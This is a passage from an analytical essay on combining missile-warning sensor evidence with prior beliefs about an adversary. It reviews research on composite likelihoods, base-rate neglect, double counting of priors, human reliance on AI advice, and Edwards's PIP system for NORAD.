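"No attack" also combines several possibilities: sunlight on clouds, test launches, research rockets and computer faults. These produce different patterns. NORAD's computers showed hundreds or thousands of false missiles in 1979 and 1980, so a false alarm of that type would seldom show exactly five. If only 10% of false alarms showed five tracks, the ratio would be 0.06 if 1% of attacks would be small and 1.5 if 30% would be. Five tracks become evidence for an attack once more than about 20% of attacks would be small.

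### Can statistics remove the assumption?

Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, discusses this difficulty in general terms. Richard Royall, a statistician who advocated likelihood ratios as the measure of evidence, had pointed out that data can raise or lower the odds of a composite hypothesis depending on how its versions are weighted, unless every version of one hypothesis fits the data better than every version of the other. He therefore doubted that likelihood ratios should be extended to composite hypotheses.

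Zhang avoids the need for weights by comparing only the best-fitting version of each hypothesis. In one of his examples, a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, and the question is whether its true success rate is above the 20% expected of the standard treatment. The best-fitting rate above 20% is 9/17, or about 53%, and the best-fitting rate at or below 20% is 20% itself. The data are 91 times more probable at 53% than at 20%. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, reaches a similar rule by treating the comparison as a form of inference to the best explanation.

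The attack that best fits the five tracks is a small one. The tracks are exactly as likely under a small attack as under a false alarm, so the ratio is 1 and the number of tracks gives an officer no evidence either way. The probability of attack would stay at 91%, however absurd a small attack might be. The rule also lets anyone raise the ratio by adding a better-fitting attack to the list. If someone adds an attack in which exactly five missiles rise in full view of the satellite, five tracks are certain under that attack and the ratio rises to 2. The list of possible attacks is open-ended, unlike the possible success rates in a drug trial, which always run from 0% to 100%.

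Zhang objects that averaging brings in outside information and may not represent the evidence objectively. That is a good objection in a trial report, where readers can bring their own views, but it is less persuasive when someone needs a probability, because the odds should not simply be multiplied by the best-fit ratio. The best-fit ratio can still serve as a limit. In this example, the probability can be no higher than 91% and no lower than 1.9%, whatever mix of small and massive attacks we assume.

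Zhang also describes a simpler proposal by another statistician, Jeffrey Blume, which is to report only how well the data fit each version of the hypothesis. The five tracks are 500 times less probable in a massive attack than in a false alarm, and equally probable in a small attack and a false alarm. Neither comparison depends on how common small attacks are.

### Three questions in place of two

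Blume's approach suggests dividing the assessment into three levels.

| Level | Question | Who is competent to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | What is physically there: missiles, debris, reflected sunlight or nothing? | Sensor engineers and operators |
| Fit | How probable is this pattern under each kind of attack and each innocent explanation? | Specialists in the adversary's forces and doctrine, working with sensor engineers |
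| Prior | How likely was each kind of attack before the alarm? | Intelligence analysts, and the leaders they advise |

The first level matters on its own because real missiles are not always an attack, as the Soviet test launches of March 1980 showed.

Edwards drew a similar line between the first two levels. He thought a calculation might be enough to tell whether anything is really there when an early-warning radar reports thirty doubtful objects and one convincing one. But he considered calculation clearly inadequate for judging how likely Russia was to have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour. This is also a question about evidence, but answering it takes an expert on Russian behaviour. He put an experienced officer at the top of his proposed system, who knew the enemy's intentions, tactics and capabilities and could overrule the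 system's conclusions.

Courts divide expert evidence in a comparable way. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, separates questions into levels, including where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether a crime took place. Experts may give opinions about what someone did if they have enough information, but these opinions are especially likely to change when the background information changes. The court decides guilt. Gill (2019), writing about DNA evidence, warns that the value calculated at one level cannot be carried over to a higher one. For example, a strong match between a bloodstain and a suspect does not give equally strong support to the claim that the suspect stabbed someone.

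Missile warning has the least data at the middle level. Barrett and colleagues, in their model of accidental nuclear war, include the possibility that officials mistake a terrorist's nuclear bomb for the start of an attack by the other superpower. They had no data or expert judgement on how likely the explosion would be to resemble such an attack, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

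An AI detector can fill this gap without anyone noticing. If engineers train it only on simulations of massive attacks, it will treat five tracks as 500 times less likely in an attack than in a false alarm. In the crisis case, it would put the chance of attack at about 2%. The usual correction for the training prior would not help, because it adjusts the overall share of attacks but not the mix of attack types. Engineers could label each kind of attack as a separate class and correct each one's prior, but they would first have to notice that their choice of simulations assumed a particular adversary doctrine.

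Even the first level relies somewhat on such theories. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) concerns a defender who chooses a detector's settings when an attacker may be tampering with its sensors. The defender weighs false alarms against the damage from missed attacks. That damage depends on the type of attacker, so the calculation includes a prior probability for each type.

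### An adversary who chooses what the sensors will see

The adversary chooses the form of the attack, and may choose one because the defender thinks it implausible. The share of small attacks may therefore depend on what the defender expects, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, study this question in fraud detection. Fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention switch to many smaller ones. Old fraud data then give the wrong probabilities, but data on honest customers remain valid because those customers have no reason to disguise anything. In missile warning, data from ordinary days could likewise still be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, but estimating the probability of the sensor data given an attack would require a model of what the attacker wants.

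Naveiro and colleagues build such a model by simulation. They guess at ranges for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs, draw values from those ranges many times, work out the attacker's best move each time, and count how often each move is best. An analyst could estimate the share of small attacks this way, but the estimate would only be as good as the guesses. The reasoning can also continue without end, because the attacker's best move depends on how the attacker expects the defender to read the data, which depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping where information runs out and using a neutral prior there.

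By this reasoning, Petrov's rule in 1983 was safest while it was secret. If American planners had known that Soviet officers would dismiss a small salvo, launching one would have become more attractive. But suspicion that an adversary will exploit such a rule can go too far, because the adversary still needs an implausible attack to achieve something.

Five missiles would have left nearly all of the Soviet arsenal intact, and their explosions would have confirmed the alarm. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, a surprise raid could cripple a fleet. Analysts should be most wary of calling an attack implausible when it would do great damage if nobody expected it.

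The adversary can also alter the data, by jamming a radar or feeding it false tracks. Engineers can add a test for such tampering, but the test is another imperfect sensor. *Deception by Design* (2015) models a computer intruder who has a fallible tool for telling real systems from decoys. If the tool flags real systems as often as decoys, its warnings are useless. Estimating how often a radar's tampering test would flag false tracks and real ones means guessing how an adversary would fake a track, and the adversary will presumably avoid the methods that engineers have tested for.

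*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only a noisy signal of which one attacked. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less, which encourages the others to attack. Expectations about one adversary therefore change how the defender should interpret the evidence about all of them, and how those adversaries behave.

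### When a crisis changes the evidence

In the running example, a crisis changes only the prior. A real crisis probably changes the false-alarm rate too, because both sides hold exercises, move forces and test equipment. Suppose this makes false alarms ten times as common. The likelihood ratio of an alarm then falls from 9,900 to 990, and the probability of attack in the crisis case falls from 91% to about 50%. An adviser that updates the prior for the crisis but keeps the peacetime likelihood ratio will overstate the probability of attack.

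Some of the unusual activity may be a response to the defender's own behaviour. Suppose an adversary that is about to attack disperses its bombers half the time, and one that is not about to attack does so 5% of the time. Dispersal then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the defender has just gone on alert, a frightened but peaceful adversary might disperse its bombers 40% of the time, which would lower the ratio to 1.25. The adviser therefore has to know what its own side did recently to read the evidence correctly.

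States also use alerts and exercises to send messages. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned colleagues that the Russians would know immediately if American forces reduced their readiness. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), which quotes him, models how a state can show that it is willing to fight. The state commits in advance to a rule that links its resolve to costly actions such as mobilising. When the state is very likely to be resolved, the best rule can be the reverse of the usual one, in which case a resolved state does nothing and an irresolute one mobilises. Real states may never signal this way, but the model shows that the meaning of a mobilisation as evidence depends on the rule the sender follows, and an outside observer may have the rule wrong.

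*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three ways in which imperfect information can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's aims or capabilities, which corresponds roughly to the prior. Misperception is faulty observation of what the other side did, which corresponds roughly to the sensor evidence. Misunderstanding concerns what each side believes about the other's beliefs, and it has no obvious place in a two-part report. For example, a defender may know that its own alert is precautionary but not realise that the adversary doesn't know this. The defender will then read the adversary's reaction as preparation for an attack.

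### How far the separation holds

In principle, analysts can restore the separation between sensor evidence and assumptions about the adversary by describing each possible attack in more detail. "A small attack" covers many possibilities, but "five missiles from Montana at midnight, with no jamming" specifies most of the adversary's choices. Engineers can then estimate the probability of the satellite's reading with almost no assumptions about strategy, and every judgement about the adversary goes into the prior probability of that scenario.

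Someone has to supply all the priors and likelihoods, and Edwards calculated that five hypotheses and 100 reports require 400 likelihood ratios. He also thought that the choice of hypotheses was largely arbitrary and that any list should leave room for some other explanation, even though its fit with the data is hard to judge. A short list of attack types is therefore a compromise, and any attack that analysts leave off it gets no weight.

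The finding about physical objects is the easiest to separate from assumptions about the adversary, provided that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Likelihood ratios for specified kinds of attack can also be reported separately, as long as the adviser states what each kind involves and allows for the effects of the crisis. A single likelihood ratio for "attack" can't be, because it includes a forecast of the adversary's choices. An adviser in Petrov's position could have reported that five tracks were strong evidence against a massive attack but didn't help distinguish a small attack from a false alarm. His superiors would still have had to judge how plausible a small attack was.

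## How well do people combine an alarm with a base rate?

A separate report gives an official two findings to multiply. In the crisis version of the running example, the official reads that the alarm is 9,900 times more probable under an attack and that the prior was one in a thousand, and should conclude that the probability of an attack is about 91%. Psychologists have given people problems like this since the 1960s. Most people get them wrong, and whether their answers are too high or too low depends on the problem.

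### Cabs, engineers and mammograms

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's (7/3 divided by 3/7), however informative the description was. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him about 84%. The two groups' average estimates were 50% and 55%.

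When the same two groups were next asked about a man with no description, they used the base rate correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But one of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. It said that Dick was able, motivated and well liked, which fits either profession, and both groups put him at 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should have left their answers at 30% and 70%, but they answered as if they had no base rate.

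In another of their experiments, people guessed students' fields of study from personality sketches. One group heard that such guesses are right about 55% of the time, and another heard 27%. The second group was less confident (56%, compared with 70% for the first), but its rankings of the fields were no closer to the base rates. An official who learns that a satellite is unreliable might likewise feel less sure of the alarm without giving more weight to the calm relations between the countries.

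The best-known problem of this kind describes a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, Bar-Hillel (1977) found a median answer of 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Only about one person in ten came near 41%. When she and others changed the order of the facts, the colours and the percentages, the typical answer still matched the witness's accuracy.

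Bar-Hillel also tried two witnesses, which is closer to a warning system with a satellite and a radar. When the first (80% accurate) said Green and the second (70% accurate) said Blue, nearly everyone put the probability that the cab was Green between 50% and 60%. Bayes' theorem gives 23%. When both said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, the average of 80% and 70%, so they were less sure with two agreeing witnesses than people usually are with one. The correct answer is 62%, which is that low only because Green cabs are rare.

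Averaging would be a much worse mistake with good detectors. In the calm case, a second independent alarm raises the probability of attack from 1% to 99%, but an official who averages two equal readings keeps the same estimate as after the first.

Doctors face the same problem whenever a screening test comes back positive. In the standard example, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the mammogram detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, according to *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier research in which clinicians given the figures as probabilities answered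 correctly in about 10% of cases.

Recent results are no better. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students in Germany. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. Hefter and colleagues also asked participants how certain they were, and scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a gap that chance could explain. The 19 senior physicians averaged −0.15 and the 11 junior ones −1.24, so clinical experience may help, though the groups were small.

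Hefter and colleagues read the negative averages as a sign of confidently held misconceptions, but with so many answers wrong, real certainty would have pushed the averages much further below zero. Many of these people were probably guessing and partly aware of it. That is mildly good news for a warning system, because an official who feels unsure may ask someone to do the calculation.

### How much depends on the question

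Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. In his reading of the literature, people almost always give base rates some weight, even in the engineer-lawyer problem. They give them more weight when they have learned the base rate from experience, when the problem is stated in counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case.

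He also doubted that Bayes' theorem was the right standard for many of these tasks, since real-world base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. The prior probability of nuclear attack is all three, so an official can reasonably distrust a figure like "one in a thousand". But dropping the prior altogether is a mistake, because that amounts to assuming a prior of 50%. With that prior, the alarm in the running example would imply a 99.99% chance of attack, in calm times and in a crisis.

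Koehler also argues that people can safely ignore a base rate when their other information already contains it. This happens in warning too, when a detector's score already includes the right prior. A reader who then adjusts the score for the base rate printed next to it counts the base rate twice and gets the wrong answer.

Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. The witness's report seems more relevant than the city's mix of cabs because it is about the particular cab. To test this, she kept the numbers and changed the story. In the new version, a pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After another breakdown, a testing device that is right four times in five identifies the more reliable motor as the cause. The base rate is now a fact about the motors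 themselves, and people's median estimate of the chance that this motor was at fault was 40%, almost exactly right.

That success was partly luck. Bar-Hillel ran seven problems that had the same figures but different cover stories, all written to make the two items seem equally relevant. The median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. People were no longer ignoring the base rate, but they still didn't know how much weight to give it.

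How people learn that the sampling is random also matters. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the engineer-lawyer problem but had people draw the descriptions at random themselves. Their answers came closer to Bayes' theorem than when they only read that the sampling was random.

The most reliable way to improve people's answers is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a single imagined population. For example, of 1,000 women in the screening programme, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. People don't have to account for the base rate separately, because the counts already include it. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this format in 1995, people reached the exact answer in about half of cases, far more often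 than with probabilities.

Later studies found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that the format helps, though by less when both versions of a problem come with a diagram. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the overall result of that analysis as 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three people in four still got the wrong answer with the better format. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that among 342 college students the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

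In missile warning, the number of false alarms per million periods can come from real records, but "1,000 attacks in a million crisis periods" is somebody's judgement expressed as a count. Natural frequencies would probably help an official combine the two findings correctly, but they might also make the prior look more certain than it is.

### The opposite error

In the 1960s, psychologists who tested this kind of reasoning mainly found that people revise their estimates too little in response to evidence, which they called conservatism. The classic demonstration uses two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. There are four more red chips than blue, and each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and the chance that this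 is the mostly red bag is 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%.

Edwards built his Air Force research around this finding and designed machine-aided systems to correct for it. His report includes an experiment, meant to be about as complicated as real military work, in which 64 people used a map of enemy territory and a long stream of reports. They too revised their estimates less than the evidence warranted.

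These results are compatible because the two errors concern different terms of the same formula. Base-rate neglect means ignoring the prior, and conservatism means giving the evidence too little weight. When a coin toss chooses between two bags, the prior is 50%, so ignoring it does no harm and only conservatism shows. In the cab problem, the prior is far from 50% and the only evidence is one moderately reliable witness, so base-rate neglect outweighs conservatism. Bar-Hillel noted that an experimenter could make people revise their estimates too much or too little by choosing how strong the evidence was relative to the base rate.

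*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people treat weak signals as stronger than they are and strong signals as weaker. This pattern appeared in laboratory tasks, sports betting and financial markets. The paper proposes that people know which way a signal points but are unsure how much to change their estimate.

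This predicts that people will underrate a good missile detector's signal, because it is very strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader perceives every likelihood ratio as twice its square root. The reader would then perceive a ratio of 4 correctly, a ratio of 1.5 as about 2.4, and the detector's ratio of 9,900 as about 199.

| Reader | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both findings correctly | 1% | 91% |
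| Uses the prior but shrinks the evidence | 0.02% | 17% |
| Ignores the prior and shrinks the evidence | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignores the prior only | 99.99% | 99.99% |

People are bad at combining an alarm with a base rate, but that alone isn't enough to predict whether a leader would overreact or underreact. In the crisis column, estimates based on the same alarm range from 17% to near-certainty, depending on which mistake the reader makes.

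Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, found that base-rate neglect persisted through many rounds of practice with feedback. People who knew the base rate and the signal's accuracy from the start learned less than people who had to discover the pattern from outcomes, apparently because they were satisfied with their first answer and paid less attention to the results. This fits Koehler's point about base rates learned from experience. Warning officers have experienced many false alarms but no real attacks, and a president has hardly any experience of either.

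### Using the prior twice

A third kind of error matters more for the choice between combined and separate reports. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) studied it in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, using a scenario about missiles. They told 255 people online about two fictional nations that had each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. Then a missile exploded successfully on the border between them, and nobody knew whose it was. Participants had to judge how good each nation was at building missiles in light of this explosion.

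The odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, that the stronger nation caused the explosion. People whom Dewitt and colleagues asked for a percentage gave an average of 78%. People did worse at the next step, when they revised their opinions of the two nations. In the group that was not asked about the source, 34.7% raised their opinion of the stronger nation only, as though they knew that it had fired. Another 12.5% raised both but favoured the stronger. Only 13.9% raised both equally, which Dewitt and colleagues treat as correct.

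Dewitt and colleagues call the error made by the 12.5% "double updating", which means using a prior belief to decide what the evidence probably is, then counting the result as fresh support for that belief. They are perhaps too hard on this group. In a standard model that starts with no opinion about either nation, the single explosion should raise the estimate for the weaker nation by about 2.4 percentage points and for the stronger by about 3.0, so it is right to raise the stronger nation's estimate slightly more. Nothing justifies the answers of the 34.7%, some of whom wrote that the stronger nation now had five successes out of seven.

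Asking people to state the odds first did not help. Nearly everyone who was asked gave a sensible probability for who had fired, but roughly a third of them then updated as if they were certain. An analyst could similarly write "probably a missile" in one paragraph and treat the missile as certain in the next.

A reader of a combined report can use the prior twice without any such slip. Suppose an AI adviser reports a 91% chance of attack during a crisis, or odds of 9.9 to 1, using a prior of one in a thousand that already accounts for the crisis. An official assumes the figure is based on satellite data alone, so the crisis must make the true probability higher. If the official thinks a crisis makes an attack a thousand times more likely than in calm times, as the running example assumes, the odds become 9,900 to 1 and the probability 99.99%. Each step is reasonable given what the official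 believes, and the only mistake is thinking that the 91% left out the crisis.

| Prior behind the adviser's figure | Figure reported | What the reader does about the crisis | Reader's conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 91% | Nothing | 91% | 91% |
| Crisis | 91% | Multiplies the odds by 10 | 99% | 91% |
| Crisis | 91% | Multiplies the odds by 1,000 | 99.99% | 91% |
| Calm | 1% | Nothing, assuming the figure includes it | 1% | 91% |
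| Calm | 1% | Multiplies the odds by 1,000 | 91% | 91% |

Even the tenfold adjustment in the second row reaches the 99% used as an illustrative launch threshold. In the fourth row, the reader has the same misunderstanding in reverse and dismisses an alarm that should be taken very seriously.

Double counting can also make a figure too low. In calm times, an official who reads "1%" and thinks "but they have no reason to attack" might divide the odds by ten, even though the adviser had already allowed for the absence of a motive. The result would be just under 0.1%, the illustrative threshold for waking senior officials.

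No experiment has tested this exact problem on people who handle missile warnings, so we can only guess how often officials would double-count. They could do so without making any arithmetic error, which makes double-counting harder to train away than base-rate neglect. A line stating which prior the adviser used, and what news it reflected, would at least give the reader a chance to avoid double-counting.

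### Readers with a machine's score in hand

An official may have both an AI's score and some knowledge of the adversary. The experiment closest to this situation is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and, independently, with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had not used the history, so the radiologists could add information to its prediction, much as an official might add political context to a detector's score.

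The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. The second mistake is double counting again, this time of the evidence instead of the prior. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

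The AI in that experiment is now several generations old. Better models would change how much weight their predictions should get, but they may not change the readers' habits. In a 2025 follow-up on online fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky again found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. In a warning centre, a confident score might therefore make an analyst check less without making the analyst's conclusion much better.

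People who study military AI tend to worry about automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which is choosing one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is better. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who did the same task in 2022.

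Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

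Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished the two. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think training explains the cadets' better results. It may well, but the samples also differ in year, nationality and skill. The young public got only 52% right in the practice rounds, no better than tossing a coin, so leaning on an adviser was not a foolish policy for them. (Kahn and colleagues did adjust for practice scores, and the gap remained.)

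Their other headline figure, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, is harder to interpret. It would make aversion far more common than automation bias. They describe counting trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and there are 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which gives about 524 AI-advised rounds. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of those rounds. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice. Some aversion is probably real, given the results with radiologists, but 45% is likely much too high.

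The aircraft task also has no base rate. It shows whether people follow a machine, but not whether they can combine its output with what they know about an adversary.

Only one of these studies, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), involved nuclear decisions. Policy and technical specialists played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. As the game went on, AI took on more tasks, first merging data streams, then supporting decisions and finally helping to choose targets. Players trusted human sources more than machine ones. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how much players discounted the AI's information, but they call the extent of it perhaps the most pronounced result.

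Some players reasoned that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others answered that people probably overestimate human intelligence reports too. Players also feared automation bias and worried that an enemy had corrupted the data, especially where everything depended on a single system with merged inputs. Some wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it did, but were not comfortable using its output.

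This was one exercise with an older generation of AI, and leaders who now use such systems every day may trust them more. A leader who discounts a machine's 91% and also double-counts the crisis could reach an estimate that is too high, too low or, by luck, about right.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that real errors can be hard to sort into these categories. Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion, because the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected correct output from their combat system. But the crew first went wrong by trusting their equipment, and they made their later mistakes largely because they trusted each other.

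### From students and doctors to heads of government

Most of the people in these experiments were students, online volunteers or clinicians, and none was a leader with minutes to decide about nuclear war. Neither lack of motivation nor lack of relevant expertise explains their mistakes well. Many of Bar-Hillel's subjects answered as part of a university entrance exam, and Kahneman and Tversky offered a bonus for good estimates. Physicians who read test results for a living do about as badly as students.

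The sizes of the errors are much less likely to carry over. Typical problems use base rates between 1% and 30%, and it is unclear how people handle a base rate of one in a million. A leader would also have staff, and a prepared staff officer could multiply 9,900 by one in a thousand in a few seconds. The experiments test unaided individuals, so they are better evidence of how a president would interpret two bare numbers than of how a well-drilled command centre would.

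Prior beliefs also work differently outside the laboratory. In an experiment, the base rate is a number that participants have just been given and don't care about. Leaders and their analysts often have strong views about the adversary. In 1973, Israeli intelligence clung to its prior instead of neglecting it, and explained away the evidence.

Bar-Hillel's account suggests why people can give a prior either too little weight or too much. They tend to ignore a bare statistic, such as "one in a thousand" or the share of Green cabs, when they have more specific information. But they do use a prior that tells a story about causes, such as "Egypt won't fight until it has long-range aircraft" or the motor's history of breakdowns. The wording of the prior might therefore determine which error people make in a crisis. Nobody has tested this on people who handle real warnings.

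## What is the case for letting the machine combine them?

The simplest argument for a combined report is that a computer can multiply a likelihood ratio by the prior odds instantly and without error, while most people given the same two numbers get the wrong answer. Supporters add that Bayes' theorem is the only consistent way to combine them. An official who accepts that an alarm is 9,900 times more probable in an attack than without one, and that the prior probability was one in a thousand, has accepted a 91% chance of attack and would be inconsistent to act as though it were 50%. Edwards defines your probability for an event as the price you would pay now for a promise of one dollar if it happens. If your prices violate the theorem, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets on which you lose money whatever happens.

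Combining the inputs consistently doesn't make them accurate, but neither does leaving them separate. An official who receives two separate findings still has to form an overall view to act on, and will do so by intuition or a rule of thumb. NORAD's two-out-of-three rule combined findings this way, and it could assign the same "high confidence" to a 9% and a 99% chance of attack.

The short time available for a decision is another reason to let the machine combine sensor evidence and adversary intent. In their model of accidental nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues assume that American leaders deciding whether to launch on warning of land-based missiles would have 15 to 25 minutes, most probably about 20. Against submarine missiles they would have at most five and a half minutes, most probably about three. Russian leaders facing submarine missiles would have at most one minute, and most probably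 none.

### Edwards's design for NORAD

In the early 1960s, Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, and explained it using a simplified version of NORAD's task. People first filter the incoming reports. Experts then take one report at a time and judge how much more probable it is under one hypothesis, such as a Russian attack, than under another, such as peace. Edwards argued that "arithmetic should never be done by men when there is a machine handy", so a computer multiplies these likelihood ratios into the running odds and displays the result to a commander.

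PIP uses ratios because the experimenters could not judge the probabilities themselves. Six of them tried to estimate how probable each of 777 invented reports was under each hypothesis, and gave up. One report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Specifying that the flowers were edelweiss would make the report less probable under every hypothesis, but this detail has no bearing on war, so it cancels out in the ratio.

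### Four ways to process the same reports

Edwards's main experiment, published in 1966, was set in a fictional 1975, with five possible wars to compare with peace. He trained 34 students, who worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, from missile-warning radars, intelligence sources and reconnaissance satellites. Eight students judged likelihood ratios for PIP. The rest combined the evidence in their heads. Ten of them revised the odds of each war after every report, six gave probabilities, and ten named a fair price for insurance that would pay out if war came. Edwards meant the insurance group to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looked at the data and decided what to do.

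Lines fitted to the final odds show how far the other groups had moved when PIP reached a given level:

| PIP | Students revising odds | Students giving probabilities | Students pricing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for war | 4.6 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for war |
| Even odds | 1.7 to 1 for peace | 1.3 to 1 for peace | 1.9 to 1 for peace |
| 99 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

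The groups agreed closely about which wars the reports favoured, but PIP produced much stronger conclusions. On a logarithmic scale, the same reports moved the odds-revising group 42% as far as PIP and the insurance group 27% as far. Edwards therefore called PIP at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival and four or five times as efficient as existing practice, although the 27% figure implies 3.7 times. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) reports that when PIP reached odds of 99 to 1, the next-best system reached 4.5 to 1.

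In a warning centre, that difference could determine whether the probability of an attack reaches the threshold for launching, which the running example sets at an illustrative 99%. Odds of 99 to 1 are a probability of 99%, while odds of 4.6 to 1 are only 82%.

The experiment also left out strong evidence, the case that matters most here. In early trials, Edwards included radar reports that almost certainly showed missiles heading for places such as New York. The students couldn't accept that the next intelligence report didn't mention New York's destruction, so he removed all such alarms. PIP was therefore tested on a long series of weak clues, and Edwards says he has no evidence about how the four systems compare when the evidence is strong.

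### Hiding the running total

In a second experiment, 11 of the same students judged likelihood ratios for nine scenarios. Six could see the system's current probabilities, which changed as they moved their levers. The other five saw only what the latest report would imply by itself. The first group moved the odds about 65% as far as the second. Edwards suspected that the first group were partly adjusting their ratios until the display showed the opinion they wanted, and he advised designers to hide the current probabilities from the people who judge the evidence.

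Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but later work supports the finding. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) describes a re-analysis of five studies which concluded that people make less extreme judgements when they are shown what their judgements imply.

PIP is an unusual combined system because the commander receives one set of odds, but the people who assess the evidence don't know the prior. This guards against biased readings like those that misled Israeli intelligence in 1973, but only when the bias would come from seeing the prior on the display. Experts still have their own opinions about the adversary.

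Edwards foresaw that hiding the total would be hard to enforce. When Kelly and a colleague, Peterson, introduced similar methods at an American intelligence agency, they let analysts see the results. They thought it unreasonable to expect analysts to take responsibility for a forecast they hadn't seen.

Edwards also thought it an advantage that the computer could discard each report after updating the odds. But a warning centre has a good reason to keep the reports. If a satellite turns out to be faulty, somebody needs to divide its likelihood ratio back out, which is impossible if only the combined odds were kept.

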